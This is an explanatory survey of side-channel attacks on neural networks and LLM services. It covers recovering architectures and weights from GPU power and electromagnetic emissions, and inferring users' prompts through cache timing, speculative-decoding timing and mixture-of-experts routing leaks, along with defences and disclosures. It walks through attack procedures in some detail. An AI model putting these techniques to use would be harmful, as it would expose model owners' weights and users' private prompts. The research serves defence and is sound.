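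Suppose a layer's estimates are input 32, filter 3, padding 1, stride 1 and output 31, and the next layer's estimated input is 32. The formula gives an output of 32, so changing 31 to 32 makes everything fit and adds only 1 to the sum. A filter of width 4 would allow an output of 31, but 4 isn't odd, and the next layer's input would also have to change.

On a Titan V, the LSTM labelled 96.8% of readings correctly. That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because three quarters of the readings came from convolutions, which are long and easy to recognise. The F1 score was only 50% for average pooling and 59% for the sigmoid activation function.

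A stricter measure is the edit distance, which is the number of operations one must insert, delete or relabel to correct the recovered sequence, divided by the length of the true one. It was zero for 40 of the 64 test networks and averaged 0.118 over all of them, so the average for the other 24 was about 0.31. The estimates of layer settings were 96% to 97% accurate for convolutional layers, even before the integer program.

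Maia and colleagues also trained the recovered architectures from scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. The copy of ResNet-101 scored 91.9% and the original 91.6%. The copy of AlexNet scored 85.3% and the original 81.7%, which suggests the two networks weren't quite the same.

The attacker's own GPU should be similar to the victim's. With two GTX 1080 cards in different computers, one for training and one as the victim, accuracy was 94.5%. When the training data didn't include the victim's model of GPU, accuracy ranged from 61.3% to 93.9%. The signal doesn't show which operation uses the output of which, so the method assumes that each layer passes its output only to the next, and it can't work out the structure of a network with complicated branches.

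### An antenna in a backpack

ModelSpy, the attack by Xiao and colleagues, uses a software-defined radio and either an ordinary omnidirectional antenna or a flat panel antenna 20 cm square. The equipment fits in a 20-litre backpack. The radio receives at 5 GHz, just below the Wi-Fi channels, and takes 8 million samples a second. Software then cleans up the samples and averages them down to 10,000 a second.

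Radio recordings are laborious to label, so the researchers looked for a substitute. On their own GPU, a profiler's record of memory traffic rose and fell with the radio signal. They trained mainly on such records, from 2,300 architectures, and then used radio recordings of 260 others to adjust the result. This raised accuracy from 92.5% to 97.6%. Because the two signals match closely, auditors could use an outside measurement to check an internal counter.

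They tested on another 260 architectures and five consumer cards: the RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070, 4060 and 4060 Ti. The architectures had between 2 and 152 layers and processed at least 64 inputs at a time. They included randomly generated networks and variants of AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, which recognize images, and of BERT, an early transformer for language.

ModelSpy labelled 97.6% of time steps with the right type of layer and got 94.0% of the layer settings right. Neither figure is the share of networks it recovered, although Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* presents the first as the attack's accuracy in reconstructing a model's layer structure.

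When Xiao and colleagues trained Maia's method on the same radio recordings, it labelled 87.1% of time steps correctly, but its average edit distance was 0.49, so about half of the sequence needed correcting. ModelSpy's average was 0.14. It did best on AlexNet variants (0.046) and worse on ResNet-101 (0.20). Because ResNet-101 has hundreds of operations, its sequence would need dozens of corrections.

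For the tests under harder conditions, they used only the RTX 3060 Ti:

| Condition | Time steps labelled correctly | Layer settings correct |
|---|---|---|
| No wall or other obstacle | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Behind a concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| 5 metres away | about 87% | about 82% |
| Busy Wi-Fi access point 1 metre from the victim | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Trained on PyTorch, victim uses TensorFlow | 66.9% | 65.3% |

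At 7 metres, the share of correctly labelled time steps fell to 42.3%. Different software reduced accuracy more than a concrete wall did, but training on both PyTorch and TensorFlow restored it to 95%.

Each test targeted a single card in one computer, and none involved a data-centre GPU or a rack of busy GPUs. The outside interference came from Wi-Fi, which looks quite different from the emissions of another GPU. Xiao and colleagues suggest that several antennas could separate the GPUs in a larger system, but leave this to future work. How hard that would be probably depends on how the GPUs share the model. Their signals rise and fall together if they split every layer between them, but overlap and change at different times if each GPU holds different layers.

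The evidence on large language models is thin too. The paper shows traces from Llama and from a model it labels ChatGPT, with visible repetition, but gives no accuracy for either. (OpenAI doesn't distribute the models behind ChatGPT, so this was presumably a stand-in.)

In the 7-billion-parameter example, a decode step on an H100 takes at least 4.2 ms for 32 layers, or 0.13 ms per layer. At 10,000 samples a second, that's barely more than one sample per layer, too few to distinguish the parts of a layer. Prefill for a 2,000-token prompt takes 28 ms, or about nine samples per layer, so an attacker could plausibly count the layers there. The radio's original 8 million samples a second contain finer detail, but also much more noise.

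### Power readings without a sensor

NVML telemetry includes readings from the GPU's power and temperature sensors. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used an ordinary account to collect both about seven times a second. They started with a laptop GPU, the GTX 1660 Ti, then moved to the A40, a data-centre card.

Readings this sparse show the average power and how fast the chip warms up, both of which vary with the size of the model, but they can't show individual layers. On the laptop, the researchers also saw power climb in steps as a small translation model produced its output. They attribute this to the decoder processing a longer text for each new word. A KV cache avoids most of that repeated work, so the steps would probably be much fainter in software that uses one.

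On the A40, the researchers made 100 two-minute recordings of each model and trained a neural network to choose among known candidates. For eight public language models from four families, the network identified the right family 89% of the time on average. For eight vision transformers, the figure was 84.75%.

The paper also reports 100% accuracy for details such as the number of attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer). This task is easier than it sounds because the classifier only had to choose among the members of one model family. The T5 family had four models, the largest with roughly 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. Meta's family had two models, with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In a separate test on nine transformers that the researchers had built, accuracy for the number of layers was 96% to 100%, again with every option known in advance.

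Chaudhuri and colleagues consider an attacker and a victim who rent separate MIG partitions of one cloud GPU, which share its power sensor. In their tests, the victim shared an A40 with other programs, and the attack still identified the model family with about 89% accuracy. But NVIDIA doesn't offer MIG on the A40, so the tests don't show that the attack works across MIG partitions. NVIDIA told the researchers that operators should disable telemetry for sensitive uses such as MIG and confidential computing.

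### What a stolen architecture is worth

Someone who steals an architecture without its weights still has to train the model, which takes data and, for a large language model, an enormous amount of computation. But knowing the architecture could save a competitor some of the time needed to find a good design. Other attacks target the weights themselves.

Most of the experiments concern a different use, adversarial examples. These are inputs with small changes, often too small for a person to notice, that make a network give a wrong answer. An attacker who has no access to the victim's network can build a substitute, find examples that fool it, and hope they also fool the victim's network.

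Maia and colleagues tried this with their recovered architectures. Against ResNet-18, about 98% of the examples worked, as many as with a substitute that had the same architecture as the victim. The success rate was 74% with a VGG-16 substitute and only 10% with AlexNet. But it was 97% with a ResNet-34 substitute, so an attacker who had guessed that the victim was some kind of ResNet would have done nearly as well.

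The results for ModelSpy are similar. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples made with its reconstructions fooled the victim model 54% of the time, averaged over five victims, compared with 31% for examples made with a mix of common architectures. The gain was largest when the victim was a vision transformer. Examples made with the reconstruction fooled it 59% of the time, compared with at most 20% for any single substitute of another type. When the victim was ResNet-101, the reconstruction did no better than an ordinary ResNet-34 (both 56%).

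So most of the benefit seems to come from knowing the model's family, which even a coarse attack can reveal. In these tests, the attacker also had the same training images as the victim, which a real attacker may not have. Chaudhuri and colleagues report success rates of 83% to 99% against two of Google's vision transformers, but they didn't compare these with the rates for a substitute of the wrong architecture, so it's unclear how much the stolen information helped.

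Ellis, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) note in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most providers of commercial language models don't publish their architectures, but that earlier work has inferred some details through limited use of a model's public interface. An attacker who wants only those details has little reason to seek physical access to the hardware.

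If the architecture is already public, the attack can only reveal which model the victim is running. That is useless if the company has announced it, but otherwise it can be more useful than learning the architecture of a secret model, because developers of open models also publish the weights. An attacker who recognises the model can download it and look for adversarial examples on an exact copy. If the company has fine-tuned the model, the public version is no longer identical, but it's probably still a better substitute than one the attacker trains from scratch.

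## Can an attacker recover the weights themselves?

A kernel's duration and average power reveal the size of a matrix but almost nothing about the numbers in it, which have a much smaller effect on power use. A register, a small storage cell next to the arithmetic units, uses more energy when more of its bits change, and the weights help determine which bits change. Noise hides this effect in a single recording. With thousands or millions of recordings, an attacker can sometimes extract it by correlation analysis, a statistical method that cryptographers developed for stealing keys.

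### Guessing one weight at a time

The attacker needs to know the model's architecture and the input of each run. They record a trace for each of many inputs, then guess a value for one weight. The guess and the known input determine the product, and so how many bits of the register change when the chip stores it. The attacker predicts this number for every run, checks how well the predictions match the traces, and repeats this for every other possible value of the weight. The value with the best match is probably the right one.

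The usual measure of the match is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here hᵢ is the predicted number of changed bits in run i, tᵢ is the measured signal at the moment the chip stores the result, and h̄ and t̄ are their averages. The value of r is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose a chip multiplies its input by a secret weight between 1 and 7 and stores the product in an empty register. With a weight of 5 and an input of 3, the product is 15, or 1111 in binary, so four bits change. Here are five runs, with the predictions for four guesses:

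| Input | Measured signal | Weight 1 | Weight 3 | Weight 5 | Weight 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 13 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| **Correlation** | | −0.22 | −0.71 | 0.93 | −0.13 |

The best guess is 5. The −0.71 correlation for weight 3 is mostly due to chance, because there are so few traces. N traces of pure noise typically produce correlations of around 1/√N, so the right guess stands out more clearly with more traces.

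The table omits the even weights because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits. Weights 2 and 4 give the same predictions as 1, and 6 gives the same as 3. If the secret were 3, no number of traces would distinguish it from 6 in this example.

A real layer adds up many products, one after another:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

The attacker recovers w₁, uses it to calculate s₁, then guesses w₂, and so on. For the nine 8-bit weights of a 3 × 3 filter, this takes 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses, whereas guessing all nine at once would take about 5 × 10²¹. After finishing a layer, the attacker can calculate its outputs, which are the inputs of the next layer.

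In principle this continues to the end of the network, but most demonstrations recovered the weights of a single 3 × 3 filter, according to *SoK*, a review of physical attacks on neural networks by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024).

### BarraCUDA

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered a network's parameters from a GPU through a physical side channel, to their knowledge for the first time. They attacked the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano, small NVIDIA boards for devices such as robots and cameras. The Nano has one SM and the Orin Nano has eight, compared with 132 in an H100.

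The attack requires the device to be open on a bench. The researchers removed the heatsink, cooled the chip with a fan and placed a small electromagnetic probe between capacitors next to it. Their oscilloscope took 10 billion samples a second, and they needed at least 5 billion to see the leak.

They also used boards on which they could set the weights, and compared runs in which one weight stayed fixed with runs in which it took random values. Wherever the two sets of traces differed, that weight was affecting the signal. This test shows when a weight leaks, but it doesn't recover the weight. To make predictions for the attack itself, they had to disassemble NVIDIA's software and work out the order in which it adds the products.

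The target was a variant of EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network with about 5 million weights.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Layers reached | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Traces needed | Up to 20 million | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million |
| Time to record and align traces | 11 to 12 days | 2 days |
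| Computation per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

Recovering 9,564 parameters at six minutes each takes 40 days on one GPU, but the work is easy to split among several. The paper gives no overall error rate. Its plots cover individual weights and show the exact value rising to first place among the candidates, of which there were about 35,000 on the Jetson Nano. The weights were random rather than trained, which matters.

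On the Orin Nano, the attack could not recover the second layer's weights. The GPU's 8-bit instruction multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds up the products before storing anything, so the value in the register depends on four weights at once. An attacker would have to guess all four together, from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) combinations. The first layer avoided this problem because its input images had only one colour channel. In a separate test on a fully connected layer, the researchers avoided it by setting three of every four inputs to zero. An attacker can't do this directly in deeper layers, because those layers take their inputs from the layers before them.

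### Why a GPU is harder to read than a microcontroller

Researchers had already recovered weights from microcontrollers, which typically do one multiplication at a time at clock speeds of tens of megahertz. The Jetson GPUs ran at 625 and 920 MHz. Their clocks were unstable, and the order in which a GPU runs its threads can vary between runs, so the same multiplication appears at different points in different traces. Aligning the traces only partly corrects this.

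The bigger problem is that a GPU does many multiplications at once. Suppose n units switch their bits independently, each adds equally to the signal, and the attacker can predict only one of them. The correlation for the right guess is then 1/√n. Chance correlations shrink as 1/√N, where N is the number of traces, so the number of traces needed grows in proportion to n. With a hundred parallel units, the correlation falls to 0.1 and the attacker needs a hundred times as many traces as with one.

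*Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect in simulations and on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. In the simulations, the signal-to-noise ratio was close to zero once more than 16 units ran in parallel. The paper focuses on measurements of the whole chip's power. A small probe close to the chip picks up some units more strongly than others, which is why the attacks on GPUs use one.

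Even so, the signal is tiny. In the slides of a talk also called *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) show correlations on the order of 0.01 for the right guesses. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.01 corresponds to as much noise as 10,000 parallel units would produce.

### Kraken

BarraCUDA attacked the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units, while *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked the tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in a language model.

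A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, called warps. On the Orin Nano, the threads of a warp jointly execute one tensor-core instruction, which multiplies 16 rows of inputs by the same weights. Each weight therefore meets 16 different inputs at the same moment. An attacker who predicts just one of the 16 results has to treat the other 15 as noise, but they depend on the same weight, so the attacker can predict them too. The new model adds up all the changed bits:

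P = Σᵢ₌₁¹⁶ HD(sᵢ, sᵢ′)

Here sᵢ and sᵢ′ are the old and new contents of register i, and HD is the number of bits in which they differ. If all 16 registers leak equally and independently, this raises the correlation by a factor of up to √16 = 4 and cuts the number of traces needed by a factor of up to 16.

The higher-order attack also uses results that the chip computes at different times. A filter slides across an image, so each weight appears in many multiplications within one run. The researchers chose two moments, tₓ and tᵧ, when the chip used the same weight. They added the predictions for both and correlated the sum with (tₓ + tᵧ)², which worked best in their tests. The method comes from cryptography, where it defeats masking, a defence that mixes random numbers into the data. The researchers used it here to reduce the number of recordings.

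Horvath and colleagues recovered all 288 weights, which were 8-bit integers, from the first layer of a small two-layer network. They again chose inputs with zeros so that each result depended on one weight. The paper gives the average number of traces as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in another. For one weight, combining three moments reduced the number of traces to about 10,000.

The paper compares these figures with the "millions" of traces in BarraCUDA, but that number better fits BarraCUDA's results for 16-bit weights. For 8-bit weights, BarraCUDA needed 300,000 traces on average. The average therefore improved by a factor of three at most, though on hardware that is harder to attack and at a higher clock speed. The figure of 10,000 is much more impressive, but it is for a single weight at a favourable probe position.

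### An antenna next to a language model

The *Kraken* experiments also included an RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. An antenna stood 25 cm from the GPU in some tests and 1 metre away, behind glass, in others. The traces clearly showed how many tokens the model generated. A comparison of 300,000 traces with fixed and random values showed that changing a single weight altered the signal, which proves that information about the weights leaks but not that an attacker can recover them.

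Horvath and colleagues gave the attacker a large advantage when they tried to recover weights. Each stored result depended on eight weights, and they assumed that the attacker already knew seven, which left 5,106 plausible values for the eighth. They tested one weight in each of three attention matrices, with 2 million traces from a metre away. The correct value ranked first in one case, fifth in another and twelfth in the third, so they recovered one weight out of three. They describe the leak as "not yet practical" to exploit.

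Without that head start, the attacker would also have to guess the sum of the other seven products, a 32-bit number, and keep it constant while varying the eighth input. This takes up to 2⁴⁴ guesses per weight. The paper argues that this is feasible with enough computing power, but BarraCUDA's timings suggest otherwise. Testing 35,000 candidates took six minutes, and 2⁴⁴ is 500 million times as many. Even if having fewer traces to process made each test 5,000 times faster, recovering one weight would take about a year of GPU time, though a cleverer search could reduce this.

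### What number formats hide

*Guess My Weight*, by Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026), uses such a search to recover a 32-bit floating-point weight exactly, without trying all 4.3 billion bit patterns. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that holds its digits. The researchers first tried 40,001 evenly spaced values between −2 and 2, predicting only the leading bits of the product. They then searched more finely around the six best values, and finally tested 22,550 exact values with all 32 bits.

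The five wrong values among the first six were the negative of the weight, and half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of the weight. They have the same fraction bits as the correct weight, much as 3 and 6 looked alike in the toy example, so the final stage had to use the sign and exponent to tell them apart.

After 50,000 preparatory traces, the attack succeeded 99% of the time with 171 traces and every time with 263 or more. But the device was an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller running at 7.37 MHz, not a GPU. It computed each product in a slow software routine, the researchers' own program marked the start of each run, and the target was the first weight in the network. The result shows that using 32-bit numbers isn't enough to stop an attacker, but it doesn't address the problems of parallelism and depth.

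Rounding can also hide a weight when a layer adds up many products. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 16-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0078 apart. If the running sum is 10 and the next product is 0.003, the sum rounds back to 10. The register doesn't change, so an attacker can't recover the weight behind that product from this run.

In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated the attack on a small trained network with noise-free measurements. They measured how often replacing a weight with the next representable number left the sum unchanged. This happened in about half of the runs for the second weight in a filter, and in nearly all of them for the last weights in the longest sums. Even with 150,000 noise-free traces, they couldn't recover every weight exactly. A similar attack on AES, a standard cipher, needs fewer than ten traces.

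But an attacker who only wants a working model may not need the exact weights, because weights that are hard to tell apart also tend to be interchangeable. With 5,000 perfect traces, the simulated attacker already had a copy as accurate as the original, classifying 84% of test images correctly.

### From thousands of weights to billions

According to the BarraCUDA slides, the computation takes 5 GPU-minutes per weight and costs $50,000 to $60,000 for a network with 5 million weights. The example model has 7 billion weights, 1,400 times as many, so the same method would take about 580 million GPU-hours and cost $70 million to $84 million.

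Training the model would take far less GPU time. With 2 trillion tokens of text, the 6PD rule gives 8.4 × 10²² operations, or about 60,000 hours on an H100 running at 40% of its full speed. The estimate in the slides is for an RTX 3080, which is slower than an H100, but not 10,000 times slower.

Better methods could greatly reduce the computation. The time to calculate a correlation is roughly proportional to the number of traces, so if *Kraken*'s 10,000 traces were enough for every weight, the computation might shrink by a factor of hundreds. The attacker can also use the same recordings for all the weights, but the recordings would be enormous. One decode step lasts at least 4.2 ms, or 42 million samples at BarraCUDA's sampling rate, so at one byte per sample, 20 million traces would fill 840 terabytes for each probe position.

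The network's depth is a more fundamental obstacle. Horvath and colleagues expected in BarraCUDA that deeper layers would need no more traces than the first, but simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, who include three of the BarraCUDA researchers, contradict this. In VGG-11, the second layer needed 500 perfect traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. Deeper layers need more traces because correlation analysis depends on variation in the data, which decreases as the data moves through the network. Recovering a working copy of all of VGG-11 took 20,000 traces. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers to recover, 200,000 traces weren't enough, and the computation had already cost more than $5,000.

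If the number of traces doubled with every layer, the 32nd layer would require 500 × 2³⁰, or about 540 billion. Recording them at BarraCUDA's pace of 2 million a day would take more than 700 years. This is only an illustration, because these simulations covered image-recognition networks, and transformers may behave differently.

It's less clear how much errors in early layers matter. In simulations, Horváth and colleagues added random noise to the weights of trained networks and found that tiny errors could ruin a network. MobileNet's accuracy stayed above 77.8% only if the correlation between the true and altered weights was above 0.9994. Qaiss and colleagues instead followed the errors that an attack produces, and found that rounding and activation functions remove many of them. Their evidence is more relevant here, since a recovered weight is often one step away from the right value,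 but it comes from perfect traces. With noise at the level of the BarraCUDA measurements, recovering even the first layer of EfficientNet-B0 took more than 10 million traces.

*Kraken* offers a way to reduce the number of weights an attacker must recover. Many companies fine-tune an open model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, so the attacker only needs the added weights. With a common setting (rank 8, for two attention matrices in each layer), the 7-billion-parameter example would have about 4.2 million added weights, and recovering them would cost $42,000 to $50,000 at the prices in the slides. But the added matrices are spread over all 32 layers, so the problem of depth remains, and the slides' price assumes that the attacker can guess weights one at a time. Some companies also merge the added matrices into the original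 weights before they deploy the model, so the attacker can no longer observe the small matrices in use.

### In a data centre

Several conditions that held on the laboratory bench would fail in a data centre. The first is that the attacker knows the inputs. A customer knows their own prompt, but the provider may add hidden instructions to it. The attacker also can't use the trick of setting inputs to zero, because a language model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, and the attacker can only choose among those lists.

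Other users' prompts also add noise. BarraCUDA's attack worked on batches of 16 inputs with 500,000 traces, but the researchers controlled the whole batch. In one of *Kraken*'s far-field tests, the batch contained 32 copies of the same input. A busy server combines the attacker's prompt with many other users' prompts, but the warp-level prediction requires knowing all the inputs being multiplied by a weight at a given moment.

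Repeated runs are also harder to get. The far-field attack averaged 500 recordings of each of 4,000 inputs. A provider could notice 2 million unusual requests, or limit how many requests a customer can send. Many servers keep the KV cache of a recent prompt, so when the same prompt arrives again, the GPU skips most of the computation that the attacker wants to record.

Placing the probe may be the hardest part of the attack. On the Orin Nano, the probe sat directly above or next to one section of an SM, on a chip without its heatsink. An H100 would overheat within moments without cooling. For large GPUs, Horvath and colleagues suggest finding each SM and scanning it separately, or using several probes at once. Either way, the effort grows with the number of SMs, and an attacker would have to repeat it on every GPU if the model ran on eight.

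Under confidential computing, a data centre's operator can't copy the weights from memory, so they would have a reason to try a physical attack. They could open a server and take all the time they need, but encryption would hide customers' prompts from them. To get known inputs, they would have to send their own prompts to the model and make sure that no one else's ran at the same time.

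## Can timing reveal what users ask a language model?

A language model that runs without shortcuts does about the same work for every token, so timing reveals roughly how many tokens the prompt and the answer contain, but little else. Length alone can still be informative. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or describe an earlier attack that inferred the target language of a translation from the total response time, because some languages need more tokens than others.

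Companies that serve language models use three shortcuts. They keep results from earlier prompts, guess several tokens ahead, and send each token through only part of the network. These shortcuts work differently on different texts, so the GPU's timing or memory use depends on the content. A fourth leak comes from the way the answer travels to the user and doesn't involve the GPU.

| Leak | Where it comes from | Who can observe it |
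|---|---|---|
| Cached prompts | The GPU skips part of prefill | Another customer of the same service |
| Speculative decoding | The GPU produces a varying number of tokens per step | Someone on the network |
| Expert routing | The GPU reads different weights for different tokens | A co-tenant, a host that runs part of the model, perhaps a physical probe |
| Packet sizes | The network protocol | Someone on the network |

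### Testing whether someone else sent a text

When a new prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, a service that has kept the KV cache can load the stored results and start computing at the first token that differs. The stored results are valid because, in these models, the results for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. For the same reason, changing one word near the start makes the stored results for all later tokens unusable.

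Suppose an attacker has a copy of a confidential 4,750-token contract and wants to know whether anyone is asking a model about it. They send the contract followed by 250 tokens of their own and request a one-token answer, so that the response time is mostly prefill. On the 7-billion-parameter model, prefill for all 5,000 tokens takes 70 trillion operations, or about 70 ms on an H100 at full speed. If another customer has recently sent the contract and the service shares its cache between customers, the model only has to process the last 250 tokens. The arithmetic for these takes 3.5 ms, but reading the weights takes 4.2 ms, so prefill takes about 4.2 ms. The attacker's answer arrives about 65 ms sooner, minus the time to load the stored results. The attacker learns that somebody sent the contract, but not who sent it or what they asked.

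In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account sent a prompt with the same first 95%. They compared 250 of the second account's response times with 250 for fresh random prompts, using a threshold that allowed a false alarm rate of only one in 100 million.

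Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache between customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache was for an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as the companies' documentation stated.

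In one series of 25 identical requests to OpenAI's embedding model, six took 32 to 39 ms and the other 19 took at least 76 ms. The slow requests probably went to servers that hadn't stored the prompt yet. This would also explain why the first account had to send a prompt 25 times before the second account could detect it, whereas once was enough at Fireworks, Perplexity and Replicate. For most services, the average precision in telling the two sets of times apart was around 0.8, where guessing gives 0.5. It fell towards 0.5 as prompts got much shorter than 1,000 tokens.

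Recovering an unknown prompt is much harder than testing for a known one. An attacker could in principle try every possible next token and keep the one that gets the fastest response, but in the example above, one more cached token saves only 0.014 ms, far less than the normal variation in network delay. Gu and colleagues could not reliably detect a single extra token. They also could not simply repeat the measurement, because their first attempt might have put the guess in the cache.

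Song and colleagues did extract prompts this way in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024). But according to Gu and colleagues, they simulated the attack without network delay, the attacker could clear the cache between attempts, and each token took over 200 measurements on average. *InputSnatch* (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also covers semantic caches, which reuse results for prompts with a similar meaning, so the attacker doesn't need the exact wording.

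Prompts that follow a known form are probably a more realistic target. If a clinic's software puts the diagnosis before 2,000 tokens of standard instructions, a correct guess at the diagnosis makes all the instructions match too and saves 28 ms. An attacker could test each diagnosis on a list once.

Gu and colleagues informed the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations. OpenAI fixed its embedding model. Giving each user a separate cache removes the leak and slows the service only slightly, since different users rarely send the same long text. The audit also revealed that OpenAI's embedding model is a decoder-only transformer, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed. The model could reuse the beginning of a prompt only if it processed each token without using later ones, as decoder-only transformers do.

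### Guessing several tokens ahead

Speculative decoding can produce several tokens each time the large model's weights are read. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the proposals before the first one it rejects, and adds one token of its own.

When the draft model proposes four tokens, a pass yields five tokens if all four are right and one if the first is wrong. Either way, the pass takes about 4.2 ms for the 7-billion-parameter model, plus the time to produce the draft. Predictable text therefore arrives in quick bursts, while text that is harder to predict arrives more slowly and steadily. Someone on the network can see this pattern if the service streams tokens as soon as they are ready.

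In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) first tested five open-source methods of this general kind. They trained a classifier on the delays between packets, and it could almost always distinguish a prompt asking for the first 50 numbers in order from one asking for 50 random numbers. In a more useful test, they distinguished conversations about medical symptoms from conversations about programming, with a success rate after ten messages of 89.5% to 99.8%, depending on the method.

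The researchers then looked for the same effect in commercial services. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 took as long on easy requests as on hard ones. A preview version from the following winter was 10% faster on the easy ones, and the April 2024 version was twice as fast on them. OpenAI had evidently introduced a shortcut that depends on content, though the timings don't show which one. The attack distinguished the two number prompts 94.7% of the time even on GPT-3.5, the least vulnerable of the OpenAI models they tested.

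Claude 3 Opus seemed safer at first, with the attack's success rate at only 60%. Anthropic's servers sometimes put several tokens into one packet, which obscured the timing leak from the GPU. But each token came with about 150 bytes of formatting, so a packet's size revealed how many tokens it held. Correcting for this raised the success rate to 100%.

On the ChatGPT website, a classifier that used both timing and size could tell medical from programming questions 79% of the time with GPT-4 and 82% with GPT-4o, compared with 50% for guessing. It could tell which of ten languages a story was in about half the time, compared with 10% for guessing. These results are the closest to real use and also the weakest. An attacker also has to keep the classifier up to date. When the classifiers were trained once and tested over the following month, accuracy on GPT-3.5 eventually fell to the level of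 guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model, while the attack on Claude worked as well as before.

An attacker who can add text to the victim's prompt can learn more. Carlini and Nasr recovered phone and credit card numbers from prompts to open-source systems by making the victim's software send many variations of a prompt and combining the timings. The attack requires a situation such as one where a dishonest app can set the template around a user's private text but can't read the text or the answer.

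The researchers notified OpenAI in January 2024 and Anthropic in April. Sending tokens at a fixed rate completely hides the timing pattern, but users lose some of the speedup from speculative decoding.

### Which experts a token visits

In each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, a small router picks the few blocks, called experts, that a token passes through. The choice depends on the token and its context. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers with 32 experts each, and activates four per layer. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts out of 32, so one layer's choice can carry up to 15 bits of information and all 24 layers up to 363 bits. Some combinations are much more common than others, which lowers the limit to 206 bits by one estimate. Identifying one token in the model's vocabulary of about 201,000 takes fewer than 18 bits, so a list of the chosen experts could contain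 more than enough information to identify the token.

*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed how a co-tenant can find out which experts a model uses. The attack targeted DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which picks six of 64 experts per layer, on an NVIDIA A6000. During prefill, the software groups the prompt's tokens by expert, so the co-tenant can see only how many tokens each expert received. It gets these counts from NVIDIA's profiler Nsight, which shows how many threads each expert's activation function used.

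During decode there is one token at a time, and the spy can look for the individual experts. It uses the GPU's buffer of recent address translations:

1. The spy reads 4 GB of its own data, which pushes all other translations out of the buffer.
2. The victim's model generates one token, and the translations for the experts it uses return to the buffer.
3. The spy reads one weight from each 32 MB region of the model and times it. A fast read means that the victim has just used that region.

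Neighbouring experts share a region, so the spy sometimes adds an expert that wasn't active. It still identified 94.3% of the active experts.

To infer text from these observations, Ding and colleagues trained classifiers on runs of the model with known text. For prompts, they used synthetic health records and tried to identify the patient's illness from a list of 116. When the record followed a short template that the attacker knew, classifiers using the true expert counts identified the illness correctly 99.9% of the time. For free text, the figure was 56.5% with short prompts and 68.8% with long ones. A small model with only four experts per layer leaked far less, and the attack identified the illness in free text less than 10% of the time. The 99.8% in the paper's abstract applies to the complete attack on the short template, not to prompts in general.

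The complete attack recovered 82.5% of the tokens in answers generated on the GPU. A related attack on a model running on a CPU recovered 92.8%. Many of the mistakes were close in meaning, such as "home" for "house", but a reconstructed answer about NVIDIA's history also gave 1989 instead of 1999. Digits activate similar experts, so the numbers in a text may be harder to recover than its topic. Accuracy also depended on the training data. When given the true expert choices, a classifier trained on financial answers recovered 76% of the tokens in medical answers, while one trained on medical answers recovered 91.5%.

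For the attack to work, the spy has to read weights from the same copy of the model that the victim is using, which separate cloud customers normally can't do. It also has to take its readings between one token and the next. Ding and colleagues write that Nsight doesn't require administrator rights, but an ordinary cloud account has no obvious way to profile another customer's kernels.

Serving many users together would also hide much of the signal. If a layer processes one token from each of 32 users at once, and each token goes to six of 64 experts at random, the chance that a given expert stays idle is (58/64)³², or about 4%. The spy would find nearly every expert active at every step.

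Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tested how much text could be rebuilt by an attacker who already knew which experts gpt-oss-20b chose for each token in all 24 layers. A simple network that processed one token at a time identified 63.1% of tokens correctly. A transformer that processed 32 tokens together, trained on 100 million tokens of web text, identified 91.2%, presumably because the surrounding words helped it distinguish between similar candidates.

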